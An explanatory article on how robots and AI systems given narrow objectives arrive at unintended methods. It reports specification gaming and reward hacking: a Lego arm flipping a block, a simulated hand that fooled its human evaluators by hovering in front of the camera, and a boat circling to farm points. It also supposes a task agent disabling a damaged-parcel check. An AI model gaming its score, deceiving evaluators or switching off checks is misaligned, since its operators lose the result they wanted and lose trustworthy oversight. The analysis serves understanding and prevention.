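# Unintended Strategies in Robots and AI Systems Given Narrow Tasks

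## How are factory robots and AI task systems told what to do?

Most robots and AI systems at work have narrow jobs. An arm in a car plant welds one seam all day, warehouse software assigns parcels to shelves, and a language model edits a program until a set of tests passes. Some narrow jobs can still be done in many ways, and occasionally a system uses a method that its designer did not want. Such a method is an unintended strategy if a search or training process kept it because it scored well. Whether a machine can produce one depends a good deal on how people tell it what to do.

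People can give a factory robot or AI task system two kinds of instruction, an objective and a procedure. An objective is the result or score by which someone selects or judges the machine's behaviour, such as forty parcels a minute on the belt. A procedure is a prescribed sequence of steps, such as moving to one point, switching on the suction, lifting, moving to another point and letting go. Both can be very narrow, but an objective leaves the method open.

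How much a task leaves open depends on the system's latitude, which is the range of methods it can choose between. The wording of the objective does not determine this range. An arm with two stored motions has only two options, even if its objective is to maximise the whole site's output, while a program with free use of the site's software has very many, even if its objective is a single number for one belt.

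### One job, four ways of instructing a machine

In a hypothetical but ordinary loading bay, a robot arm with a suction gripper moves parcels from a trailer onto a conveyor belt. A light beam at the head of the belt counts each parcel that passes. The company wants the parcels placed on the belt undamaged and one at a time.

The simplest way to instruct the arm is with a taught program. A technician uses a hand-held panel to steer the arm to where a parcel will lie, stores that position, does the same at the belt, and adds the commands for the suction. The robot controller, a computer attached to the arm, then replays these steps. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the statistical yearbook of the industry's international association, takes its terms for this from the standard ISO 8373. An industrial robot runs under automatic control when it follows its task program, "a set of instructions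 for motion and auxiliary functions" that defines the intended task. A system integrator (a firm that builds robots and other equipment into a finished installation) may write the program, or the user may, since many suppliers now offer hand-guided programming and online collections of ready-made programs.

Such a program does not score the result. The technician can write branches into it, such as "if the gripper detects no parcel, wait two seconds and try again", but each branch is one more prescribed step. The controller does minimise the difference between each joint's actual position and its programmed position, correcting it many times a second. It can vary the current in the motors to do this, but it cannot change the path the technician programmed.

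A taught program works only if parcels lie where the technician expected them, which they do not in a trailer of mixed boxes. A planner instead works out a new movement for each box. An engineer gives it a model of the arm and the trailer, limits (no collision with the walls, no joint beyond its range) and a cost function, which is a formula that assigns a number to any candidate plan. The planner generates candidates, computes the cost of each and sends the controller the plan with the lowest cost it has found. This makes it an optimiser, which is any process, whether planning, evolution or training, that searches over methods and keeps those that score better.

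Suppose the cost is simply the time taken in seconds. A heavy box lies at the back. Lifting it clear takes 6 seconds; dragging it half a metre across the boxes underneath takes 4. The planner returns the drag. The engineer never chose dragging, and may never have thought of it, but the limits allowed it and the cost favoured it. Seconds were a proxy here, a measurable score standing in for what the company wanted. The engineer can repair the formula:

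cost = seconds + w × metres dragged

Lifting still costs 6 and dragging now costs 4 + 0.5w, so lifting has the lower cost when w is greater than 4. Alternatively, the engineer can forbid dragging outright, so the planner can't use it even when it costs less.

Engineers can't write down a penalty for every way a soft bag can sag, so they use learned policies for tasks like this. A policy is any rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A learned policy is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next small movement. Engineers train these policies in two main ways.

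The first is learning from demonstrations. People steer the arm by remote control through some hundreds of parcels while a computer records, moment by moment, what the cameras showed and what the person did. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

error = average over all recorded moments of (network's movement − person's movement)²

A robot arm that learns from recordings of people moving parcels is trained to match their movements, not to maximize the number of parcels moved, so it copies both their good and bad habits. If the arm drifts slightly from anything in the recordings, the network has to extrapolate. Its next movement may then take the arm further off, and the errors add up.

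Reinforcement learning dispenses with the example. The arm, usually a simulated one because the process takes a great many attempts, tries movements that are at first close to random. After each step a program issues a reward, r, and training makes those movements more likely that tended to come before high reward. The quantity it pushes up is the expected total

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over many attempts and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let the reward be 1 each time something breaks the light beam at the head of the belt. A parcel on the belt earns 1. So does the same parcel if it rolls back and passes the beam again, and so does the gripper itself if it swings through. Nobody has listed the permitted methods, and which of them training settles on depends on which ones the attempts happen to reach. Where engineers cannot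 write the reward as a formula at all, they can train a reward model, a second program that learns from people's judgements to score behaviour. Either way, the selecting normally ends before the arm goes to work. In the bay the finished network just runs.

In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Paul Miller, an analyst at the market research firm Forrester, says that engineers once coded the steps for grasping a soft, yellow, curved object but can now tell the robot to "pick up the banana". Miller values the flexibility of giving the robot an objective instead of a procedure. This also gives the robot more latitude in how it carries out the task.

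A task agent is a language model that receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps. In the bay, a manager might type "keep the line moving" and connect the model to the camera counts, the belt's speed control, the arms' job queue, the alarm log and the staff's messaging system. The model reads the goal and the current state as text and writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as more text, and the loop repeats until the model stops. The model might send a second arm to a slow trailer, as the manager intended. It might also raise the belt speed until boxes fall off, or switch off the check that pulls damaged parcels aside, since both would also satisfy the literal instruction. The instruction contains no number, so the scores that shaped the model's behavior come from its developer's training, which the manager cannot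 see or change.

With the two kinds of learned policy on separate lines, the differences come out as follows.

| Instruction | Who or what settles the method | When | From what range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught program | Technician or integrator | Before work starts | One path and its written branches |
| Planner with a written cost | The planner's search | Before each movement | All plans that the model and the limits admit |
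| Policy from demonstrations | Demonstrators, by way of training | During training | Roughly what the demonstrators did, less predictable beyond it |
| Policy from reinforcement learning | Training, by way of reward | During training | Whatever the attempts reached |
| Task agent | The language model | Step by step, during the job | All sequences of actions that its tools and permissions allow |

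One site can use these systems in layers. A task agent picks the trailer, a planner finds the path, and a controller follows it exactly as received. The controller therefore won't correct a poor choice by the agent.

### How many machines work in each way?

Factories have used taught robots for decades. In September 2026, the International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 11% more than in 2024, and 59% of them went to China. The Turkish daily Sözcü gives the federation's totals more exactly, as 5.08 million and 603,000, in *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı*. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

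The stock figure of five million robots is partly an estimate, but it is good enough as an order of magnitude. For every country except Japan, the federation's statisticians add up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that each robot works for exactly twelve years. Müller mentions a pilot study from 2000 that pointed to a lifespan nearer fifteen years, and cheap recent models that may not last five.

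The figures for what the robots do are uncertain. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59% of new robots worldwide went into handling and machine tending (feeding and emptying other machines) and 16% into welding and soldering. But these may well be figures for Türkiye alone, because they appear in a paragraph about Türkiye, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye ranks 17th in global robot market* gives the same two percentages in an account of the Turkish market. The split by customer industry is more certain, though a year older. Of the 542,076 robots that Müller counts as installed in 2024, the electrical and electronics industry took 24%, carmakers and their suppliers 23%, and metal and machinery firms 16%. The customer's industry is unknown for 14%.

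None of these figures shows how many robots run a learned policy. Müller sorts robots by mechanical structure, industry, application and territory, so a palletising robot is counted the same way whether a technician taught it the positions or a neural network steers it. Because an industrial robot is by definition reprogrammable, its owner can also switch between these methods years after the robot was counted. The International Federation of Robotics' *top 5 global robotics trends 2026* describes robots that use AI to work independently as "becoming more common", but measuring their share would require a different kind of survey.

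Miller's judgement agrees with the history. In January 2026 he told ITPro that most physical automation in factories and logistics isn't autonomous, because either a person operates it remotely or it follows "a laboriously programmed set of instructions" with little or no ability to deviate. He didn't quantify "most". His statement also covers a different population from the five million, since the federation excludes remotely operated manipulators from its industrial count. Still, the claim is plausible, and an analyst who studies the advance of autonomy has no obvious reason to understate that advance.

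Not all buyers want robots to have more latitude than they do now. In the same article, Susanne Bieller, the federation's general secretary, asks how much true autonomy a warehouse needs, since its routes and division of labour are usually well organized already. Miller's example of a useful machine is a mobile robot that one person loads, that drives itself to the production line, and that another person unloads.

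The industrial total excludes mobile robots, which statisticians count as service robots. If a mobile robot carries an arm, they count the arm as industrial and the platform as service. At its September 2025 press conference presenting *World Robotics 2025*, the International Federation of Robotics reported 199,000 new professional service robots for 2024. That figure covers a sample of 293 manufacturers out of 944 and was not projected to the rest. Software does not count as a robot, so every figure above omits the planner that directs a warehouse and the task agent that directs the planner, although both have more latitude than any welding arm.

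### Four kinds of unwanted outcome

When a parcel ends up on the floor, the cause can be one of four quite different things.

A malfunction occurs when a system departs from its program or policy because a part fails. For example, a suction cup's rubber wears thin, air leaks in, and the robot drops the box halfway to the belt.

A designer's error here means only a fault in the procedure. Suppose a technician stores the point where a robot arm releases boxes onto a belt, and fitters later lower the belt by thirty centimetres. The arm then follows its program exactly and lets go of every box in mid-air. Safety standards deal with the harm such an arm can do to a person in its way.

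Unintended strategies come from a search for behaviour that meets the designer's objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, takes its leading example from a 2017 Lego experiment. The researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The trained policy turned the block upside down, which also raises that face and is much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that meets the stated objective without achieving its purpose. When the objective is a reward used in training, such behaviour is usually called reward hacking.

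Strategic behaviour in the strict sense is behaviour selected for its effect on what another party sees, believes or does. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a case of this, in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object using the judgements of people who watched it through a camera. The resulting policy held the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators, and they rated it as one. That score depended on what people saw, whereas the flipped block would have scored the same with nobody watching. Strategic behaviour can also be what a system's makers want, as when a poker program bluffs well.

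The last two kinds are arguably designer's errors as well, since somebody wrote a bad reward or set up a poor camera. Krakovna and colleagues would largely agree, since they blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked properly. This seems right about responsibility, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to foresee the problem. A colleague who reads a program can see an error in the procedure and its consequence, such as the arm letting go thirty centimetres too high. But a colleague who reads "reward the height of the bottom face" has to imagine how a search might exploit it, and the flipped block is obvious only afterwards. Theorists have formally defined when a score is open to this kind of exploitation, but a colleague cannot use the definition to predict which trick will appear.

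### A test, and a quarrel about words

An outside observer can often tell which kind of outcome they are looking at by testing whether the behaviour changes when the score changes. The observer keeps the machine, the task and the search the same, changes the scoring so that the suspect method is no longer rewarded, and runs the search again.

The worn suction cup drops boxes whatever the score. The badly taught arm has no score to change, and only a new release point will help. Once w passes 4, the planner that dragged boxes stops doing so at the very next box, so the cost function caused the dragging. For the Lego arm, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller reward would have to require the top face of the red block to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A flipped block meets neither condition. If the test is sound, a policy trained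 on that reward should not flip the block.

Testing for strategic behaviour requires a second change, to what the other party can perceive. For the grasping hand, one would add a camera at its side, keep the same evaluators and task, and train again. If the hovering disappeared, that would show it had persisted because of its effect on the evaluators' view.

The test works only if the selection is run again. A trained policy whose network no longer changes will keep flipping blocks however one rewrites the reward, because the reward affects the policy only during training. Two training runs on the same reward can also produce different habits, so a careful experimenter repeats the old condition several times along with the new one. A behaviour that persists may simply score well under both versions of the reward. Task agents are harder to test. The manager of the loading bay can reword "keep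 the line moving" and watch what happens, but this shows how the model responds to instructions, not whether some score in training produced the habit. Finding that out would require training the model again, which in practice only its developer can do.

Many people dislike the vocabulary of this field, with some reason. Words like "strategy", and especially "cheated", seem to credit a machine with motives, but the Lego policy had no wish to avoid work. Such words can also shift blame from the person who wrote the reward to a device that can't be responsible for it. Krakovna and colleagues use similar language when they compare their agents to a student who copies homework, write of an agent's "creativity", and describe the grasping policy as learning "to fool" its evaluator. The homework comparison is flawed because a student who copies knows what the teacher wanted, while the Lego reward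 had no term for stacking.

Specification gaming can be described without words that imply the machine has intentions. The definition requires a stated objective, an intended outcome, and behaviour that meets the objective but misses the outcome. The only intention involved is the designer's. An experiment can test whether a score selected the behaviour, as above, and the answer does not depend on what, if anything, went on inside the machine. Biologists similarly describe the reproductive strategies of plants without implying that plants have intentions.

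This reply is enough to justify "strategy", and also "strategic" in the strict sense, because the hovering hand needs no beliefs about the people at the screen. It doesn't justify "cheat", which implies knowingly breaking a rule, because a score-based test cannot establish that. There is little reason to ask whether a Lego arm knows a rule, but a language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing about rules and may have been given the rule in plain text. Whether it in some way registers the rule then has to be investigated separately.

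The test also cannot determine whether a behaviour is unwanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move startled human experts and proved pivotal. In both cases a search found something its designers had not foreseen. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. The two differ only in whether they served the purpose of the people who set the task, and in the block's case the score had left that purpose out.

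## What can a robot with a fixed program do that nobody intended?

The first industrial robots replayed stored steps, and many robots still do. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an introduction to the current robot safety standard by the American standards body ANSI, traces the idea to a patent that the engineer George Devol filed in 1954. His machine, the Unimate, stored digital commands step by step. Robots still have a teach mode for entering the steps and a play mode for repeating them.

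Such a machine can surprise its owners, and it can kill. It can't discover a strategy, because nothing in it compares one method with another. In play mode the controller only works out

next step = f(current step, sensor readings)

A person wrote the robot's program, f, and it doesn't change between the first cycle and the millionth. Nothing in it measures how well the last cycle went. A screen beside the robot may show boxes per hour, but only the supervisor uses that number.

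### One cycle of a palletising cell

In a hypothetical cell (a robot with its fence and surrounding equipment), an arm takes boxes from a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet, six to a layer and five layers high. The fence has one door. The cycle can vary at four points.

| Condition | If yes | If no | Who chose the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the door closed and locked? | The arm may move | The arm stops until someone resets it | Safety engineer |
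| Does the light sensor detect a box? | The arm goes to the pick-up point and switches on the suction | The arm waits | Programmer |
| Does the suction gauge show a grip? | The arm lifts the box and places it | The arm tries once more, then stops and lights a lamp | Programmer |
| Are there 30 boxes on the pallet? | The conveyor takes the pallet away and the count returns to zero | The next cycle starts | Programmer |

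The door switch is an interlock, a device that prevents an action until a condition is met. The other three conditions are ordinary branches in the task program.

The controller also calculates where each box goes. Let n be the number of boxes already on the pallet, and let each box be 400 mm long, 400 mm wide and 250 mm high. The programmer can then write

x = x₀ + 400 × (remainder of n ÷ 3)

y = y₀ + 400 × (whole part of r ÷ 3), where r is the remainder of n ÷ 6

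z = z₀ + 250 × (whole part of n ÷ 6)

For the fourteenth box, n is 13, which gives the position (x₀ + 400, y₀, z₀ + 500), the middle of the first row in the third layer. The technician never steered the arm to that point, so in a weak sense the arm goes somewhere nobody has shown it. But the formula gives exactly one position for each n, and the programmer could have listed all thirty in advance.

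Four yes-or-no conditions have at most sixteen combinations, and several lead to the same response. A planner that could choose the order of the boxes within each layer would have 720 options per layer, or about 190 trillion for the whole pallet. The fixed program uses one order, and if another would save two seconds per box, the arm won't use it until a person edits the program.

Many welding robots carry a sensor that measures where the seam lies, so the torch still follows it when a sheet sits 3 mm to the left. The program shifts the path by the measured amount and stops if that amount exceeds a limit, so this correction is itself a fixed rule. Some controllers also adjust their motor commands over repeated cycles to reduce vibration. Strictly speaking, these controllers are optimisers, because they search for commands that score better on vibration. But they can only make slight changes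 to the motor currents along the same path, which leaves little room for an unwanted method.

### When the program is right about the sensor and wrong about the world

A robot may be programmed to start a motion whenever something breaks a light sensor's beam. The programmer assumes that the object is a box, and it usually is, but anything else that breaks the beam starts the same motion.

In November 2023 a robot arm at a produce warehouse in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting it. The arm lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets and failed to distinguish the man from a box, according to the BBC, which relied on the Korean news agency Yonhap. Early press reports are weak evidence about exact causes, but if this one is correct, the arm handled the man as it was programmed to handle a box, and no score rewarded it for doing so. In that case, the accident resulted from a fault in the procedure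 or the safeguards around it, rather than from an unintended strategy.

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched American records of workplace deaths for *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). He found 41 deaths involving robots. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them, and in 78% the robot struck the person. A count of deaths can't establish how each robot's software worked, but learned control was rare in factories for nearly all of that period. A robot arm following a stored path can hit a person standing in the way without making any choice about how to do its task.

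A robot collision also started a fire at a highly automated grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London. In July 2021 its operator, the British online grocer Ocado, reported that three robots had collided on the grid of rails where they run above stacks of crates. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Ocado's short public explanation did not establish whether a worn part, a lost radio signal or a software error caused the collision, so the case could be a malfunction or a designer's error. It is a less clear example of a fixed program than the palletiser, because central software directs the robots and may optimise their routes. Even so, a collision takes robots out of service and stops orders, so it is hard to see what measure of warehouse performance could have rewarded it.

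### Correct rules that block each other

Some faults appear only when several machines follow the same sound rules at once. For example, mobile robots might drive clockwise around a block of shelves, with one junction at each corner, under two rules that prevent collisions: a robot never enters an occupied junction, and it holds its own junction until the next one is free. With three robots on the loop, one junction is always empty, so a robot can move. When a fourth enters, each robot waits for the one in front, and all four stay there until a person intervenes.

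Computer scientists call this deadlock, and they analysed it long before warehouses had such robots. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must hold together:

- Only one party at a time can use a resource (here, a junction).
- Each party keeps what it has while waiting for more.
- Nobody can take a resource away from its holder.
- The parties form a circle in which each waits for the next.

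The engineer can break the circle by either admitting at most three robots to the loop or letting one robot back out.

The four robots stand still because they are following fixed rules. No process compared waiting with moving and found waiting better, so the robots are not refusing to give way, though it may look like a stand-off. They would stand still just as long if the company doubled the value it placed on deliveries. The programmer's mistake is hard to find by reading the program because neither rule is wrong by itself, and a trial with three robots would not have revealed it.

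The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of interactions between machines that work together as a whole. But it deals mainly with injury, and a deadlock that leaves four robots standing still injures nobody. The company using the robots to move parcels therefore has to find such expensive deadlocks itself.

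### When people do the searching

A fixed program can still acquire an unintended strategy through the changes people make to it. Suppose a plant manager judges a spot-welding cell by the number of car doors it finishes per hour. A technician shortens each weld from 0.30 to 0.27 seconds and keeps the change because the count rises. The next month she tries 0.24 seconds, the count rises again, and she keeps that too. Each small change also weakens the welds, but the count doesn't measure their strength.

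The technician's edits and the manager's figures together form an optimiser, and it was this optimiser that searched for a better result. The robot searched for nothing and only replays the short weld, which is therefore an unintended strategy of the whole arrangement. If the manager began to count only doors that pass a strength test, the technician would probably change the robot's program to make the weld longer again.

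The same pressure can undermine safeguards. The arm stops every time someone opens the door of the palletising cell, and each stop reduces output. An operator whose bonus depends on output has a reason to tape down the door switch. A standard that dealt only with the robot's program would not cover this. The European Union's regulation requires guards that are not easy to bypass, and it makes manufacturers consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour".

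### Limits that ignore the task

The main safety standard for industrial robots sets limits on motion that apply regardless of the task program. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the third edition of ISO 10218-1 and covers the robot itself. A second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, covers the finished installation, because the hazards depend on what the robot is used for. The first part has separate clauses on stopping, speed and the space in which the arm can move.

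It distinguishes three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while a safeguard such as the door switch triggers a protective stop. A normal stop is the ordinary way to end work. There is also a monitored standstill, in which the motors may keep their power but any movement of the arm triggers a stop.

Speed monitoring compares the arm's actual speed with a set limit. The builder can restrict the arm's space with a steel block that it cannot pass, a switch that cuts the drive at a certain angle, or a boundary in the safety software. The standard also provides for dynamic limiting, where the boundary changes during the cycle. For example, an arm with two loading stations can keep out of the left one while a person fills it.

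Stopping time needs a limit of its own because builders use it to decide how far people must stay from the arm. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop after a light curtain detects them, the person covers

1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres

before the arm is still. The curtain has to stand at least that far from the danger. If a heavier load then stretches the stop to 0.7 seconds, the person covers 1.12 metres and the curtain is 32 centimetres too close. A function that limits stopping time is there to prevent this, and ISO provides a similar one for stopping distance.

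The European Union's regulation adds rules about how the parts work together. Opening a movable guard that has an interlock must trigger a stop, and dangerous functions must not start until the guard is closed. A stop command takes priority over a start command. Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it with a separate command. If connected equipment would be dangerous to leave running after one machine stops, the stop controls must stop that equipment too.

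These measures are strong because they work without anyone having to identify the fault. The arm stops at its boundary whether a technician mistyped a coordinate or a sensor failed. But someone who repairs or reprograms a robot may have to work inside the fence, where the door can't protect them, so the standard has separate provisions for reduced speed and for enabling switches that a person must hold.

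The standard also no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be verified as collaborative. An arm that is safe with a foam gripper can injure someone if it holds a knife, even at the same speed and on the same path.

### Europe's rule for machines whose behaviour evolves

From 20 January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will apply to new machines, including some whose behaviour nobody programmed step by step. Under section 1.2.1 of its Annex III, the control system of a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy must not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Where software ensures a safety function, it must be possible to record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays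 safe.

The movement half of this rule is fairly easy to check, because an engineer can draw a boundary in millimetres and measure whether the arm crosses it. The task half is harder because, as Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, users often decide what a robot does and where, and they change their minds. A new robotic hand or a software update may also let the robot do more. Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, expects technical standards to specify how a limit can adapt to such changes.

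The word "task" raises a further difficulty. The legal wording doesn't specify how detailed a task description must be, so it doesn't settle how much freedom the robot has. A manufacturer could define the task as "place boxes on the pallet", which covers nearly every way of placing a box, or as a list of permitted motions, which leaves the robot little use for learning.

### Does a frozen model count?

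Most learned policies don't change after training, and lawyers and engineers disagree about whether these "frozen" models have "self-evolving" behaviour.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition and argues that frozen models count, expressly including reinforcement learning policies frozen after training. On this reading, the law covers learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. Such behaviour can be hard to predict even if the network never changes again.

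TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German inspection companies, takes the opposite view in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026). It holds that the Machinery Regulation's AI rules do not cover fully trained systems, which it regards as especially important in practice, and it presents this as a defect. The paper argues against taking product sectors out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and a larger gap in machinery law would strengthen that argument. Intertek has an interest too, since a broad reading creates more work for certifiers.

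*Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation by Gorenflos López (2025) for the German machinery builders' association VDMA, quotes recital 55, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law. Under this recital, software is exempt from compulsory outside checks if it can neither learn nor evolve and was programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The taught palletiser clearly qualifies. A frozen network meets the first condition because it no longer learns, but arguably fails the second because nobody programmed its functions in the ordinary way. Gorenflos López places many gradations between the extremes and suggests that an official guide might clarify them.

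The wording seems to favour the narrower reading slightly. The European Union's general principles require manufacturers, when they place a machine on the market, to assess hazards that may arise during its lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That phrase describes change after sale, which a frozen model does not undergo. But Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because knowing that a network won't change does little to help a buyer who can't foresee what it will do.

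The answer affects which machines an outside body must assess. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories of machinery that need this assessment. Two of them cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, such as a learned detector that stops the arm when a person approaches. A network that only chooses where to put boxes would not need the assessment on either reading. But the rule about task and movement space isn't limited to safety functions, so the dispute decides whether that rule applies to the network.

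A recent amendment may not settle the argument over what counts as "self-evolving" behaviour. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, reports that machinery law has been the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine since 27 July 2026. The text that the Council of the EU (2026) published before signature requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028. However, Mahler explains that a safety component in a machine counts as high-risk only if machinery law requires an outside assessment, which depends on whether the component's behaviour is self-evolving. Unless the Commission defines that term, it could remain unclear which components the new requirements cover.

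### A bad choice inside the fence

Even a perfectly clear boundary does not control what a robot does inside it. Suppose the palletising arm's thirty calculated positions are replaced with a learned policy whose training rewarded boxes stacked per minute. The policy might put a heavy crate on a carton of eggs because that place is nearest, or press a soft box down hard to make room for the next. In both cases the arm would still be stacking boxes inside its fence and below its speed limit, so the limits on its motion would not stop it.

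People can get hurt as well. A badly stacked pallet can tip over an hour later in another part of the building, even if the arm obeyed every limit on its own movement. The European Union's regulation requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations, which is broad enough to cover the pallet. But the rule specifies only the result, so someone still has to predict which choices would be unsafe. Mahler accepts that limiting a robot's task and space may not be enough, since it could still do something unexpected and harmful, and he sees this as the reason for the added duties to record data and allow correction. Recorded data helps investigators after an accident, but preventing one through correction depends on somebody noticing the problem in time.

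When a robot arm runs a fixed program, a person has already chosen a path inside the boundary, so the boundary matters only if the arm leaves that path. If a search chooses the path instead, the boundary limits which methods the search can use, but any bad method within the boundary remains available unless the score or another rule excludes it.

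## Why can a narrow objective still permit unwanted methods?

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets laid out along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the staff assumed a high score would go with finishing the race, and trained the program on the score. The trained program steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

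An objective can hardly be shorter than "score points", but it left open every way of steering that the controls allowed.

Three conditions together led the boat to circle in the lagoon. During training, it tried many ways of steering, some of which were strengthened. Circling was one of the methods it could find, although nobody wanted it. The feedback favoured circling because each lap earned more points than the same time spent racing.

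An unintended strategy develops only if the system searches for strategies, the unintended one is available to it, and the feedback rewards it. A boat that replays a recorded lap does not search. If a wall closed off the lagoon, training could not find the strategy of circling there. If the game rewarded progress round the course, training might come across the lagoon by chance but would not reinforce circling in it. A short objective does not by itself remove any of these conditions. It changes what the feedback favours, which may or may not help.

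### When is a count of scans a safe score?

Before any training starts, an engineer can ask whether the score and the purpose could ever disagree about which of two methods is better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues turned this question into a definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They take two rewards, R₁ and R₂, and a set of policies. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R₁, and J₂(π) is its expected total under R₂. The two rewards are hackable on that set if it contains two policies, π and π′, for which

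J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is what the designer wants, then moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the reward the designer wants. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two methods equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse method higher.

Suppose a robot arm takes parcels from a heap, passes each one under a scanner and drops it into the bin for its destination. The company wants parcels in the right bins but judges the arm by scans per hour. The figures below are invented.

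| Method | Scans per hour | Correctly sorted parcels per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful picking | 500 | 495 |
| Fast picking | 600 | 570 |
| Rescanning the same parcels | 900 | 100 |

If the arm can only pick carefully or pick fast, the scan count is a safe proxy for correct sorting. Fast picking causes 30 errors an hour instead of 5, but it also sorts 75 more parcels correctly, so it scores higher on both scans and correct sorts.

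Suppose a new gripper lets the arm hold a parcel under the scanner and turn it back and forth. Switching from fast picking to rescanning raises the scan count from 600 to 900 but lowers the number of correct parcels from 570 to 100. The scan count is now hackable, even though the objective is the same. Whether a score is safe therefore depends on which methods are available. Even thorough testing of the scan count with the old gripper would not have revealed this problem.

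### How mixed methods break a safe score

An engineer who notices the rescanning might replace the scan count with a cruder score that gives the arm 1 point for every hour of picking, careful or fast, and 0 for every hour of rescanning. This score is unhackable on the three methods in the table. It gives careful and fast picking the same points and ranks both above rescanning, so it never contradicts the company's ranking.

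But the arm might also mix its methods. If it picks fast in nine hours out of ten and rescans in the tenth, it correctly sorts on average

0.9 × 570 + 0.1 × 100 = 523

parcels an hour, which is more than the 495 from careful picking. Its score is only 0.9 points an hour, though, while careful picking earns the full point. Moving from the mixture to careful picking raises the score and lowers the number of correct parcels, so this proxy is hackable too.

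Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this happens with almost any proxy once the set of policies is rich enough. Their main result concerns stochastic policies, which give each possible action a probability. On the set of all such policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so ranks no policy above another, or if both rank all policies in exactly the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but its first corollary includes both. Neither case helps a designer who wants a simpler score, because a system can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a proxy with an identical ranking is no simpler in any way that matters.

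The proof depends on the fact that an expected total is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all situations s and actions a

The visit count F(s, a) measures how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is the direction in that space in which its total rises fastest.

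Suppose that on a flat map the proxy rises towards the north and the true reward rises towards the north-east. A step to the west-north-west goes slightly north, so the proxy rises, but it also goes slightly away from the north-east, so the true reward falls. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ. If the set contains all stochastic policies, a small change in the probabilities can produce a small step in any direction, so this step always leads to another policy in the set.

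The argument needs only a small region of policies within which a policy can be varied slightly in any direction. Skalse and colleagues show that such a region exists among the policies that come close to the best proxy score, and also among those that nearly always choose the same action, so considering only one of these smaller sets doesn't help.

A finite set of policies is different because there are gaps between its points, so a small step from one point usually doesn't reach another policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward on such a set has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. To find one, they start with the true reward and gradually rotate its direction towards a reward that would reverse the order of two policies. The two policies tie just before their order flips. Stopping the rotation there gives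 a proxy that treats them as equal but reverses no pair of policies, much as the crude score did with careful and fast picking.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The visit counts of any two policies always lie on one line. If the only policies are careful and fast picking, any proxy ranks them in the right order, in the wrong order or as equal, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, hackable or constant, respectively. This minor correction means that the guarantee requires at least three methods rather than two.

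### Fewer methods or fewer words?

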